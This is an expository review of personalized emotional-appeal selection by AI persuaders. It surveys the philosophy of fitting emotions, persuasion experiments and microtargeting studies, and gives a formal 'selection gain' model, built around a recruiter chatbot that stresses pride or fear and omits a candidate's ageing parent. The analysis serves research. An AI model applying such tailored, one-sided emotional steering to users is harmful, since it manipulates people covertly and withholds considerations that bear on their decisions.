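# Personalized selection of emotional appeals by AI persuaders

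## What does it mean to choose an emotional appeal for each person?

Personalized selection of emotional appeals is the practice of choosing, for each person a persuader wants to influence, which emotion to evoke and which to avoid evoking. An emotional appeal is a message, or part of one, meant to persuade by evoking an emotion, and its target is the person it addresses. A persuader can choose appeals this way without lying, because most situations warrant several emotions at once and the persuader can pick among them. Good salespeople have long done something like this by intuition. Language models, which developers train on very large bodies of text to predict the next word, can now write messages and hold conversations on request. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that covertly adapt to their users, notes that such models make personalized messages inexpensive to produce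 in large numbers.

A recruiter's chatbot might urge two people, Ana and Ben, to accept a job abroad. Each has reason to feel four emotions: hope, because the new job offers better work; pride, because the company picked them over other candidates; fear, because their present team will shrink next year; and sadness, because they would leave an ageing parent behind. The recruiter's system predicts that pride will move Ana most and fear will move Ben most. Ana's messages therefore keep returning to why the company wanted her, while Ben's are mostly about the shrinking team. Everything the chatbot tells them is true, but it never mentions the parent to either of them.

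### When an emotion fits

An emotion fits when its object merits it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*. Admiration fits an admirable person, and fear fits a real danger. In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished whether an emotion fits from whether it is morally good to feel, in a paper that Yao, a critic of theirs, calls "now-canonical". Whether an emotion is useful is a third question. In *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions*, Szanto and Tietjen (2025) note that amusement at a joke during a funeral may fit, because the joke is funny, and still be unwise. An emotion can also be useful without fitting. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason imagines a demon who threatens to torture someone unless they admire a thing that isn't admirable. Admiration would be extremely useful to the victim, but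 it would not fit. Mason also mentions a recently widowed parent for whom feeling all the grief that fits may be morally bad, because it would harm the children.

If the recruiter would rather Ana didn't feel sad about her parent, that isn't evidence that her sadness is out of place. The sadness would fit even if she would decide more calmly without it. Similarly, Ana's pride helps the recruiter persuade her, but that doesn't affect whether the pride fits. It fits because the company really did prefer her.

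The chatbot could say only true things and still evoke an emotion that doesn't fit. Szanto and Tietjen point out that hope depends on how likely the hoped-for outcome is, so Ana's hope fits only if the new post stands a fair chance of giving her better work. An emotion must also be the right size, and Mason argues that size includes more than how the person judges the object. In his example, a man correctly sees a danger as mild, yet thinks of nothing else and is desperate to get away from it. His fear doesn't fit because it is out of proportion. If the messages to Ben mentioned the shrinking team so often that he could think of nothing else, his fear wouldn't fit either, even if he estimated the risk accurately. A persuader can therefore make a fitting emotion unfitting by pressing it too hard.

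Whether an emotion fits may also vary from person to person. Szanto and Tietjen propose asking whether an emotion reflects what really matters to the person who feels it. On that view, sadness at leaving a parent fits Ana if the parent matters to her, while a candidate long estranged from his family might have no such sadness to suppress. A chatbot that talked to each candidate about what that candidate cared about could then be choosing emotions by whether they fit. The example therefore stipulates that all four emotions fit both people, so the expected effect on the target is the only ground for choosing. In real cases, some of the emotions may not fit. Olson (2023), reviewing D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism*, complains that they don't make clear how anyone reaches justified conclusions about what is fitting. An experimenter who wanted to use fitting emotions would need a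 way to identify them, perhaps by asking participants which emotions they would stand by after reading all the facts.

### Stressing one emotion and suppressing another

We judge whether emotions are fitting one at a time, so all of a person's emotions can be fitting even if they notice only part of a situation. Philosophical work on salience addresses this problem. In *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language*, Whiteley (2024) calls content salient when it grabs the audience's attention, which a speaker can achieve by mentioning it at all, repeating it, saying it louder, flagging it with a word such as "remember", or putting it first. Order is the subtlest of these methods because the words can stay the same. Diners spend more when a wine list opens with the most expensive bottle than when the same list opens with the cheapest. But Whiteley reports that people tend to attend most to what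 comes first when the subject is familiar or interesting to them, and to what comes last when it is neither.

Selective emotional salience means evoking some of the emotions that fit a situation while avoiding others. A printed job advertisement does this when it flatters every reader and never mentions family. With personalized selection, the persuader chooses which fitting emotions to stress and which to omit based on how it expects each person to react.

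The persuader chooses which emotions to stress and which to suppress, and these choices require different knowledge. To decide what to stress, the recruiter needs to know which of the emotions that favour the job would move Ben most. To decide what to suppress, the recruiter needs to know which fitting emotion would stop him from taking it, and whether he would feel that emotion unprompted. If Ben phones his ageing mother every evening, avoiding the subject of her will achieve little. *Harmful Salience Perspectives* (Whiteley, 2021) similarly distinguishes attention to things that should not be salient from too little attention to things that deserve it.

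In the job-abroad example, the chatbot personalizes only which emotion it stresses. It doesn't mention the parent to either Ana or Ben, and a mass mailing could leave out the same thing. The omission would be personalized if the recruiter had the chatbot raise the subject with another candidate, such as one whose father wants her to go. An experiment that varies only which emotion a message stresses therefore leaves half of the practice untested, namely choosing what to omit for each person.

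### Lies, unfitting emotions and other kinds of tailoring

Choosing an emotional appeal differs from lying because it changes what the target dwells on, not what they believe about the facts. Sales chatbots seem to rely far more on emphasis than on invention. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how persuasive chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, while fabrication appeared only 3 points more often. Flat descriptions were 42 points more common for unsponsored books. This resembles stressing some emotions and suppressing others, except that the chatbots did it with products rather than with the emotions that bear on one decision. Emphasis and untruth were also hard to separate, since embellishment was 43 points more common for sponsored books.

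Some appeals evoke an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative, including making someone feel guilty for preferring a different option. If the chatbot made Ana feel that she was letting the recruiter down by hesitating, it would be evoking guilt that nothing in the situation merits. Her pride, by contrast, has a basis in fact, and whether a one-sided appeal to it is also manipulation depends on the theory of manipulation one accepts.

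Personalized selection is one kind of tailoring, which means changing a message to suit a known or inferred characteristic of its recipient. Persuaders can tailor much besides emotion. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a system for marketing property that asks each buyer to rate features of a home, combines the ratings with how strongly the home displays each feature, and emphasizes the features that score above a threshold. Two buyers thus read different facts about the same house. Those facts may affect their emotions, but the system doesn't choose which emotions to appeal to. Persuaders can also change the tone from formal to warm while keeping the same facts and emotional appeal. Or they can appeal to different values, presenting the same policy to one voter as fair and to another as patriotic.

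Political studies often tailor messages to people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the simplest method gave the model the participant's initial attitude on a scale from 0 to 100 and their written reasons for it. More elaborate versions added age, gender, education, party and similar data. A model with that information could have adjusted its evidence, its tone or its emotional appeals, so a difference in persuasion would not show which adjustment caused it. Research on microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to individuals or small groups, has the same problem.

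Many other studies start from a psychographic profile, which describes a person by personality, values or motives instead of age, sex or income. The usual scheme for personality is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions such as worry). People receive a score on each trait, usually from a questionnaire. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) cites research that linked these scores to twenty categories of words in people's writing. A recruiter might guess from Ben's high neuroticism score that fear will move him, but the score measures a general tendency, not which emotion would persuade him to take a job.

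### What studies compare

Researchers report the size of a persuasive effect in several units. If 20% of candidates accept the job after one message and 25% after another, the difference is 5 percentage points. The odds of accepting are the number who accept divided by the number who don't. Here they rise from 20/80 to 25/75, so the odds ratio, the second divided by the first, is about 1.33, where 1 would mean no difference. When the outcome is a rating, researchers often use *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). On a 100-point scale of willingness with a standard deviation of 25, a rise of 5 points gives *d* = 0.2. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *Does tailoring matter*, a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results) of 57 studies of tailored print material on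 health behaviour, found an average effect of *r* = .074. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.15.

These numbers mean little unless we know what the tailored message was compared with. The effect in that meta-analysis varied with the type of comparison. Three types matter for personalized selection.

Some experiments compare matched messages, which should suit the person who receives them, with mismatched messages, which should suit somebody else. If pride should suit Ana, she would get a message that appeals either to pride or to fear. If she is keener on the job after the pride message, pride may have attracted her or fear may have put her off, and the comparison can't separate the two. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) makes this criticism of research on matching messages to people's motives, and reports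 two experiments in which mismatched messages could actively reduce persuasion. One remedy is to add neutral messages. Joyal-Desmarais did so in an earlier experiment with 1,101 people, on appeals for a non-profit organization matched to political orientation, and found that good matches and bad matches each had a separate effect. In practice, though, a recruiter's realistic alternative to personalization is to send everybody the same message, not to send badly matched ones.

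When a matched message is compared with a generic one, the result depends on how good the generic message is. If the generic message is a bare description of the post, a message that appeals to pride may do better just because it evokes an emotion. Argyle (2025) found that microtargeted messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. *Sensed but Not Told* cites studies in which messages tailored to personality or values did better than generic alternatives, and other large studies in which microtargeting added little to strong generic prompts. Differences in the quality of the generic message could explain part of that disagreement.

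Personalized selection can be compared with the best single appeal, which is the message with the highest average effect when everybody receives it. Suppose a recruiter's system chooses an appeal for each person, and pride works better than fear on nearly everyone. By picking pride, the system would do well against both a fear message and a bare job description, but the recruiter could have had the same success by sending the pride message to the whole list without knowing anything about anyone. Only a comparison with that pride message would show this. If the facts and the quality of the writing are the same on both sides, any remaining advantage must come from differences between people that the system has used correctly. The average advantage over the best single appeal is the selection gain. A political study by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, which MIT News covered in 2023,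 applied this kind of standard by comparing targeted advertisements with the one expected to persuade best across the whole population.

### Two claims to test

The claim is that choosing a fitting emotion for each person persuades more than using the best single appeal for everyone. For this to be true, people must differ in which emotion persuades them, and the persuader must be able to predict which emotion will work on each person. Testing the claim requires measuring what people decide or how their attitudes change. Asking them how persuasive they found a message is a poor substitute, and *Sensed but Not Told* treats perceived persuasiveness and actual persuasion as separate outcomes.

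The claim about noticeability is that targets are less likely to detect one-sided emphasis when it is tailored to them. This is plausible because Ana has no false sentence to catch, she never sees Ben's message, and her own interest in recognition may make so much talk of it seem natural. But a message that matches her ambitions too closely could trigger her persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about influence tactics and use to recognize and resist them.

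Noticing can mean several things here. Ana might notice that the chatbot is flattering her but not that the parent is missing, or she might notice the missing parent but assume that every candidate got the same pitch. An experiment would need to ask separately about the flattery, the omission, and whether the pitch was personalized, then compare her answers with those of people who received an equally one-sided appeal that went to everyone.

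## Do people differ in which emotion persuades them?

Choosing an emotion for each person can beat the best single appeal only if the emotions rank differently for different people. Suppose a recruiter's pride message raises Ana's willingness to take a job by 10 points on a 100-point scale and Ben's by 4, while a fear message raises hers by 6 and his by 2. Ana is easier to persuade than Ben, but pride works better on both, so the recruiter gains nothing by choosing an emotion for each of them. Personalizing the appeal would help if fear worked better than pride on Ben.

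Researchers look for such differences by testing for an interaction, where the effect of one thing (here the emotion) depends on another (the person). Ana and Ben show that an interaction can occur without a crossover, because pride beats fear for both of them, but by 4 points for her and 2 for him.

### Fear and enthusiasm have different effects

For *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) recruited 286 Massachusetts residents during a two-candidate Democratic primary for governor in the summer of 1998. He told them that he was studying what people learn from television news, then showed them a local broadcast with a campaign advertisement in the break. He made the advertisements for the study so that he could change the emotion without changing the argument. In one experiment (116 people), the narrator read an optimistic script, accompanied by either plain pictures of local communities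 and government buildings or uplifting music and warm pictures of children. In the other (118 people), the narrator read a gloomy script, accompanied by either the same plain pictures or discordant music and grainy images of violence and drug use.

The table gives the change, in percentage points, that the emotional music and pictures produced. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

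| Share of viewers who | Enthusiasm added to optimistic script | Fear added to gloomy script |
|---|---|---|
| definitely intended to vote | +29 | +8 (not significant) |
| kept their earlier preference | +16 | −8 (not significant) |
| came over to the advertisement's sponsor | −10 (not significant) | +26 |
| remembered a related news story | −13 (not significant) | +21 |

Enthusiasm made viewers more eager to vote and more loyal to their existing preference, while fear persuaded them to change it. Brader explains this using a theory by the political scientist George Marcus and colleagues. It holds that enthusiasm signals that things are going well, so people stick to their habits, while fear signals a threat, so they stop and reconsider. Brader's estimates of what influenced viewers' choices fit this theory. With enthusiastic music and pictures, the contribution of earlier preferences rose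 from 14% to 37%. With frightening ones, it fell from 21% to 2%, and viewers relied much more on their opinions of the candidates' policies and character.

Changing the emotion therefore changed the kind of effect as well as its size, which gives a persuader one reason to use different emotions with different people. Enthusiasm strengthened the existing preferences of both supporters and opponents, whichever candidate had paid for the advertisement. A campaign might do best to appeal to enthusiasm in its supporters and fear in everyone else. Similarly, if Ana already leaned towards the job abroad and Ben towards staying, the recruiter might appeal to her pride and his fear without knowing anything about their personalities.

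Brader's experiments don't establish that crossover, because he never compared fear with enthusiasm directly. Each emotion had its own script, since frightening music would have sounded absurd over an optimistic one, and he warns against comparing results across scripts. The groups were also small (52 to 64 people). The result for fear and persuasion is statistically strong, but the 29-point rise in intentions to vote only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and viewers reported their intentions soon after the broadcast. He also didn't test whether the fear was warranted. Grainy pictures of drug use can frighten people whether or not drug use is getting worse. Brader suggests that later researchers add different emotional cues to the same neutral news report and examine how individuals' responses differ, which would come close to testing personalized selection.

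In a preregistered study, Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues (2025) found that anger influenced people's policy views much more than fear did. Negative emotions in general increased support for protectionism, immigration restrictions, redistribution and climate policy, but didn't strengthen populist attitudes. Positive emotions had little effect on policy views but weakened populist attitudes. These average effects would help a campaign pick the best single appeal for its purpose, but they don't show whether the best appeal differs between voters, since anger could be the best choice for all of them.

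### Gains, losses and regulatory focus

The most developed account of why people would differ is regulatory focus theory, which the psychologist Tory Higgins proposed in 1997. It distinguishes two ways of pursuing goals. People with a promotion focus try to achieve things they hope for, and pay attention to gains and missed gains. People with a prevention focus try to meet their obligations and stay safe, and pay attention to losses and avoided losses. Everyone does both, but people favor one, either as a lasting disposition (a chronic focus) or in response to the situation (a situational focus).

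Each focus comes with its own emotions. Someone who wants to gain feels cheerful or hopeful when things go well and dejected when they don't, while someone who wants to avoid losing feels calm when things go well and fearful or worried when they don't. If Ben has a strong prevention focus, news about the shrinking team concerns the sort of outcome he watches for, and he would ordinarily fear it.

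According to regulatory fit theory, promotion-focused people prefer to pursue goals eagerly and prevention-focused people prefer to pursue them vigilantly. When a message invites people to act in the way they prefer, it feels right. This feeling makes them value the message more, although they can also discount it. *Promoting Water Conservation Based on the Matching Effect of Regulatory Focus* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people who read a fitting message about fruit and vegetables ate about 20% more of them over the next week than people who read a mismatched one. The 20% does not measure the gain over a neutral message.

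Most studies of regulatory fit vary whether a message talks about gains or losses. Wang and colleagues also varied emotion. They showed 82 residents of Hangzhou, China, either a cheerful or a sad film clip, then gave them information about saving water that stressed either the benefits of saving it or the downsides of wasting it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to pass the information on. Those who read about the downsides were more willing if they had seen the sad clip (6.19, against 4.97 after the cheerful one). The cheerful clip made people slightly more willing to share the benefits (5.65 against 5.19), but that difference could easily be chance. When the researchers asked a week later how often participants had shared such information, the interaction between film and message narrowly missed significance.

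In a second experiment, 36 students each took part twice, a week apart. One group always got combinations that the researchers counted as fitting (cheerfulness with benefits, sadness with costs), and the other group always got the reverse. Attitudes to the information were more favourable in the fitting group (6.31 against 5.33), a difference of almost one standard deviation. The difference in willingness to share again fell just short of significance, and reported sharing did not differ reliably. If the two groups were the same size, a difference had to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant. Significant results from small experiments therefore tend to overstate the true effect, and journals are more willing to publish them than null results.

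These experiments are less relevant to personalized selection than they sound, because the researchers did not measure anyone's regulatory focus. They tried to create a focus through the wording of the message and assigned the wording at random, so there was no reason to expect the groups to differ in character. A campaigner who believed the results would try to make everyone sad and then send them all the highest-scoring version, the one about costs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a lasting focus would have the same effect.

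Their choice of emotions is also questionable. In the usual version of the theory, the unpleasant emotions are sadness and dejection for promotion and fear for prevention, so pairing sadness with prevention doesn't test that version. A simpler explanation, which the researchers raise, is that people in a bad mood respond well to bad news and people in a good mood to good news. That would account for the results without regulatory focus. The films also had nothing to do with water, so the sadness was a leftover mood, whereas the recruiter wants Ana to feel proud about the job offer itself.

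Some later experiments on exercise did measure people's lasting focus. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting physical activity*, gave a questionnaire on regulatory focus to 121 undergraduates at a Chinese sports university, then had each read one of two messages chosen at random. One listed the benefits of physical activity, such as better immunity and less disease, and the other listed the corresponding harms of inactivity. The effect of focus depended on the message. Among students who read about harms, those who leaned more towards promotion were less willing to exercise. Among those who read about benefits, focus made no reliable difference. In the water experiment, too, only the prediction about costs held up.

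The exercise result does hint at a crossover. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the message about harms works better on the average student, and the message about benefits on students who lean towards promotion somewhat more than average. The messages also make nearly the same factual claims, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing a change of emphasis alone. But the researchers varied whether the messages emphasized benefits or harms, not which emotion they evoked. They measured "emotional intensity" afterwards on a scale that covered both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so a high score doesn't identify which emotion a reader felt.

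In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues tried to focus 101 students on either their hopes or their duties. Some recalled their hopes and then helped a drawn rat through a maze to a piece of cheese. Others recalled their duties and helped the rat escape a hungry eagle. Each student then read one of the two exercise messages and reread it every morning for a week. Students whose message fitted their assigned focus reported about 280 minutes of vigorous exercise that week, compared with about 126 for the others (converted from the study's scoring). This difference (*d* = 1.47) is very large for an intervention made up of a short text and a maze task.

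There are reasons to doubt this finding. The students reported their own exercise. The maze task had shifted their focus by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how convincing, moving and motivating the message was accounted for roughly an eighth of the effect on vigorous exercise, so most of the effect is unexplained. The finding needs a larger replication, ideally with devices that record exercise.

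Regulatory focus might affect how readily a message makes people feel an emotion, or what the emotion does to them once they feel it. Catellani, Biella and colleagues (2023) collected data on the first possibility in *A theory-based and data-driven approach to promoting physical activity through message-based interventions*. They measured the regulatory focus of 564 Italian adults, sent them a message about exercise every day for two weeks, and then asked what emotions the messages had evoked and how involved they had felt. People who were more promotion-focused reported more hope and calm, while those who were more prevention-focused reported less of both.

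Hope was associated with greater involvement, and calm with less. In the researchers' statistical model, involvement led people to think harder about the messages, which in turn strengthened their intention to exercise. The researchers therefore recommend that messages to prevention-focused people try to raise hope, because these people feel too little of it, and that messages to promotion-focused people make them less calm.

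That advice goes against simple matching, in which a persuader uses the emotion someone is already inclined to feel, such as hope for promotion-focused people. Catellani and colleagues instead recommend supplying the helpful emotion that the person lacks. Their data can't settle which policy persuades more, because they randomly assigned the wording of the messages (in terms of gains or losses) but not the emotions. People who were already interested may have come away more hopeful. In their model, hope also has the same effect on everyone's involvement, so it might be the best emotion to stress for all 564 participants, even if some are harder to make hopeful.

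### Attitudes that rest on feeling

Researchers have also studied whether a person's attitude is based on beliefs or feelings. Ben might dislike the idea of working abroad because he has compared salaries and rents, or because he dreads living alone in a strange city. Psychologists call the first kind of attitude cognitive and the second affective. An emotional message should have more effect on an affective attitude, since it changes the feelings behind the attitude. If Ben's dislike comes from dread, a comparison of rents would not reduce it.

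Existing attitudes usually mix feeling and information, and a person who feels strongly about something may also know a lot about it. To separate the two, Fabrigar and Petty (1999) created new attitudes in the laboratory, some through feeling and some through information, and then tried to change them. Emotional persuasion changed the attitudes based on feeling more than those based on information.

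A person's attitudes may rest on emotion for one subject and on reasoning for another. Ben may be calculating about jobs and sentimental about football. People also differ more generally in how much they seek out strong feelings (need for affect) and how much they enjoy thinking, including working through arguments (need for cognition). Psychologists measure these on separate scales, so a person can be high or low on both.

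Haddock and colleagues (2008), in *Should Persuasion Be Affective or Cognitive?*, tested whether these traits change which messages work. An emotional message was more persuasive to people high in need for affect and low in need for cognition, and an informational message was more persuasive to people with the opposite profile. People high in need for affect were also better at recognizing material from the emotional message later, so the traits seem to affect what people take in. This is more direct evidence on lasting traits than experiments that try to create a temporary focus.

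But these experiments compare an emotional message with an informational one. If the recruiter knows that Ben has a high need for affect, she might send him something emotional, but she still wouldn't know whether to stress fear, pride or hope, since a person who seeks out strong feelings might respond to any of them. The messages also differ in more than emotion, because the informational one contains facts that the other lacks. For personalized selection, need for affect is mainly useful for deciding how much emotion to use. It could also identify people on whom emotional appeals wouldn't work.

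### Passing moods

A persuader can also take account of someone's current mood. DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2004), in *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion*, put participants in a sad or an angry mood and then gave them a message with a sad or an angry overtone. The message was more persuasive when its overtone matched the reader's mood. Since both moods are negative, the effect depended on the specific emotion and not only on whether it was negative.

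The researchers explain the result through people's expectations. Sad people judge sad events more likely than they otherwise would, and angry people do the same for infuriating events. A persuasive message usually warns or promises that a decision will have some consequence. If that consequence is sad, a sad reader finds it more probable and so finds the argument stronger. Suppose Ben is angry because his manager has just taken credit for his work. A message about how unfairly his firm treats its staff might then persuade him more than one about how lonely the office will be next year, even if both are accurate and he would normally care more about the loneliness.

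Here the best appeal for the same person changes from day to day, so a lasting psychographic profile could mislead the recruiter. A recent sample of Ben's mood would help, and he might reveal it in a message typed that evening. The persuader could also keep the same appeal and wait until he was in the right mood, or try to create that mood, as the experimenters did. Wang and colleagues similarly advise placing advertisements about the costs of wasting water in television programmes likely to make viewers sad, which requires knowing about the programme but not about individual viewers.

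Mood matching seems to conflict with the advice from the exercise study. A system that matched messages to moods would give a sad person a sad message, while one that supplied missing emotions would give hope to a person who had little. Both could be right, because DeSteno and colleagues used expectations to explain changes in attitude, while the exercise researchers were explaining involvement with messages sent over two weeks. Still, a recruiter who knew only that Ben was feeling low would get opposite advice from the two studies, and neither study tested the other's recommendation.

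The mood in such experiments is also unrelated to the message's subject. If Ben's anger at his manager makes him overestimate how unfair the rest of the firm is, the message works partly by exploiting that mistake. Anger at real unfairness may still be fitting, but a message that matches his mood could make him angrier than the facts warrant.

### The average effect of matching

The largest body of evidence on matching concerns motives. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experimental tests with 206,482 participants. Messages matched to people's motives were more persuasive than comparison messages, by an average of *r* = .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22), or a *d* of about 0.4. The researchers put the average effect of other kinds of tailoring much lower, at below *r* = .10. The outcomes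 included attitudes, intentions, self-reported behaviour and observed behaviour.

Motives here mean goals, needs, values and concerns. A typical experiment might try to recruit volunteers by telling sociable people about the contacts they will make and altruistic people about the good they will do. Others choose between appeals to independence and togetherness according to a culture's values, or between messages about gains and losses according to a person's regulatory focus. Need for affect is only one of many motives studied, so emotion is a small part of this research, and the average does not estimate the effect of matching fear to one person and pride to another. Many of these experiments also change the facts along with the motive, as when one volunteer reads about networking and another about helping the poor.

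The average also combines experiments that compared matched messages with neutral or generic ones and experiments that compared them with messages that conflict with the person's motives. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that matching looks most effective when compared with conflicting messages, so part of the *r* = .20 comes from mismatched messages reducing persuasion.

In the meta-analysis, matching worked better when researchers matched messages to something in the situation, such as the kind of product on sale, than to individual differences. It also worked better when researchers created a motive in the laboratory, as in the experiment with the rat and the eagle, than when they measured one that people already had. The meta-analysis counts these laboratory experiments as matching to the situation, because the message suits the task that participants have just done and not their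 usual motives. A recruiter trying to work out Ben's disposition would be matching to an individual difference that already exists, and should therefore expect a smaller effect than the average, as should advertisers who match messages to personality.

Study results also vary widely around the average. Some studies found no effect, and in others matched messages did worse than mismatched ones. Publication bias could have inflated the average if experiments in which matching failed were less likely to be published. The researchers checked for this with sensitivity analyses and funnel plots, but such checks can't recover missing experiments. A funnel plot graphs each result against its precision, so missing small studies with weak effects leave a visible gap.

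According to Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, persuaders who match messages to people have to assess each person, decide who should get which message, and make sure nobody receives one meant for somebody else. They conclude that if most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad matches, a single generic message that conflicts with nobody's motives could persuade about as well with much less effort.

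## How much can choosing per person add to the best single appeal?

Calculating the selection gain requires knowing how each emotion would affect each person. Let tₑ(x) be the effect of stressing emotion e on a person with traits x, such as the number of points by which an appeal to pride raises Ana's willingness to take the job. If E means the average over everybody and maxₑ means the highest value among the available emotions, then

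selection gain = E[maxₑ tₑ(x)] − maxₑ E[tₑ(x)]

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the emotion that moves them most. The second is the average effect of the best single appeal. The gain can't be negative, because a persuader who knows all the effects can always send everyone the best single appeal. The gain is zero when one emotion works best on everyone.

### A worked example

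Suppose 60% of the recruiter's candidates belong to group A and 40% to group B. The table shows how many points each appeal adds to their willingness to take the job.

| | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for everyone | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Hope for everyone | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| The better appeal for each person | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

Fear is the best single appeal. Choosing the best appeal for each person adds 1.2 points, or 27%, over using fear for everyone. The whole gain comes from group B, whose members get hope instead of fear.

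No real system identifies everyone correctly. Suppose the recruiter's system guesses each person's group with accuracy p, whichever group they belong to, and sends the appeal that suits its guess. Group A then moves by 6p + 3(1 − p) points on average and group B by 5p + 2(1 − p). Weighting the groups by their sizes gives 2.6 + 3p. With 60% accuracy, the system yields 4.4 points, the same as sending everyone the fear appeal, and with lower accuracy it does worse. With 80% accuracy it yields 5.0, which is half of the possible gain over fear for everyone. The 60% threshold equals group A's share of the candidates because a wrong choice reduces the effect by 3 points in either group, and fear is the right choice for 60% of the candidates.

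A calibrated system would avoid doing worse than the best single appeal because its probabilities reflect how often it is wrong. When it gives people a 70% chance of belonging to group B, about 70% of them do. In this example, hope is the better choice only for someone who is more likely than not to be in group B. With 1,000 candidates, a system with 55% accuracy would correctly label 220 of the 400 people in group B, but it would also put that label on 270 of the 600 people in group A. Only 45% of the people labeled B would belong there, so fear would still be the better choice for them. A calibrated system would therefore send fear to everyone and get 4.4 points. If personalized messages do worse than the best single appeal in a large experiment, the persuader probably relied too much on weak predictions.

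### More emotions and weaker predictions

More generally, suppose a persuader can choose among several emotions that are equally effective on average. Each emotion's effect varies between people along a bell curve with standard deviation s, and a person's response to one emotion doesn't predict their response to another. If the persuader's predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects, the selection gain is about 0.56 × r × s for two emotions, 0.85 × r × s for three and 1.03 × r × s for four.

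A calibrated system that knows little about people predicts something close to the average effect for all of them, so its predictions vary less than the true effects do, with a standard deviation of r × s. The system picks the emotion with the highest predicted effect for each person. The highest of two random draws from a bell curve lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on average (0.85 for three draws, 1.03 for four). Because calibrated predictions are right on average, the people who receive the chosen emotion move by that much more on average.

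If s is 3 points and r is 0.3, choosing among four emotions adds about 0.9 points, compared with 3.1 if predictions were perfect. Doubling r doubles the gain, but going from four emotions to eight raises it by less than 40%, so a persuader with many emotions to choose from still needs good predictions.

Two of the assumptions make the gain look larger than it would usually be. One is that the emotions are equally effective on average. With two emotions and the same values of s and r, the gain is 0.5 points if their average effects are equal, but less than 0.2 if one average is a point higher. The other is that responses to different emotions are unrelated, although some people may be easier to persuade with any emotion. If the effects had a correlation of 0.5 across people, the gain would fall by about 30%, even with equally good predictions.

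Experimental estimates can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose four emotions have exactly the same effect on everyone, and a researcher measures their effects separately in a large number of small groups, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2 points. In each group, one emotion will have the highest estimate by luck, and that estimate will be about 2 points too high on average. Putting these estimates straight into the formula would give a selection gain of nearly 2 points when the true gain is zero. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the messages using one set of responses and measuring their effects using another.

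### A direct test with political advertisements

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) split their work into two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people on an online survey platform either received basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements for it. The policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 participants each got the basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement that performed best overall, or the one the model chose for them.

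According to MIT News, choosing each person's advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the advertisement with the highest expected effect. Perfect choice added only 27% in the example with fear and hope, so the effects of the advertisements MIT News describes must have differed a good deal between groups, relative to their average size.

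But the advantage varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller still in a second experiment that modelled a less common kind of campaign. The researchers also let the model use up to four characteristics, including ideology, age and moral values, but the extra ones added nothing. Perhaps party already captured most of the difference that these traits could predict. Extra traits also divide the first-phase sample into smaller groups, which makes it harder to tell which advertisement works best in each. If the recruiter has only a few hundred past candidates to learn from, a detailed psychographic profile could make the system's choices worse.

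The 70% figure is the closest published estimate of the gain from choosing per person, but the model chose between whole advertisements, so we can't tell from it how much choosing the emotion alone would add.

Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, ran a similar experiment with a weaker comparison. On 28 October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, 1,416 people each saw one of five real advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen at random. An algorithm learned from their answers and picked an advertisement for each of the next 845 people. Among the 586 participants who identified with neither party and hadn't yet voted, targeting increased the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and reduced the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1. It had no reliable effect on Democrats, Republicans or the whole sample.

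Beating a random advertisement is easier than beating the best one. In the example above, a recruiter who chose between fear and hope at random would get 4.1 points, so perfect choice beats random choice by 1.5 points but beats using fear for everyone by only 1.2. Jacobs-Harukawa tried to separate the two sources of improvement, and attributed 98% of the effect to matching people with advertisements, since the algorithm had used all five about equally often. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw only the best single advertisement. The finding also comes from one small subgroup, and the result for voting intentions lost statistical significance under a different model.

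### Similar effects across groups

Other large studies suggest that people's responses vary too little for a persuader to gain much by exploiting the differences. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments that used the same design over 29 weeks. The control group saw a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions was not statistically significant. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

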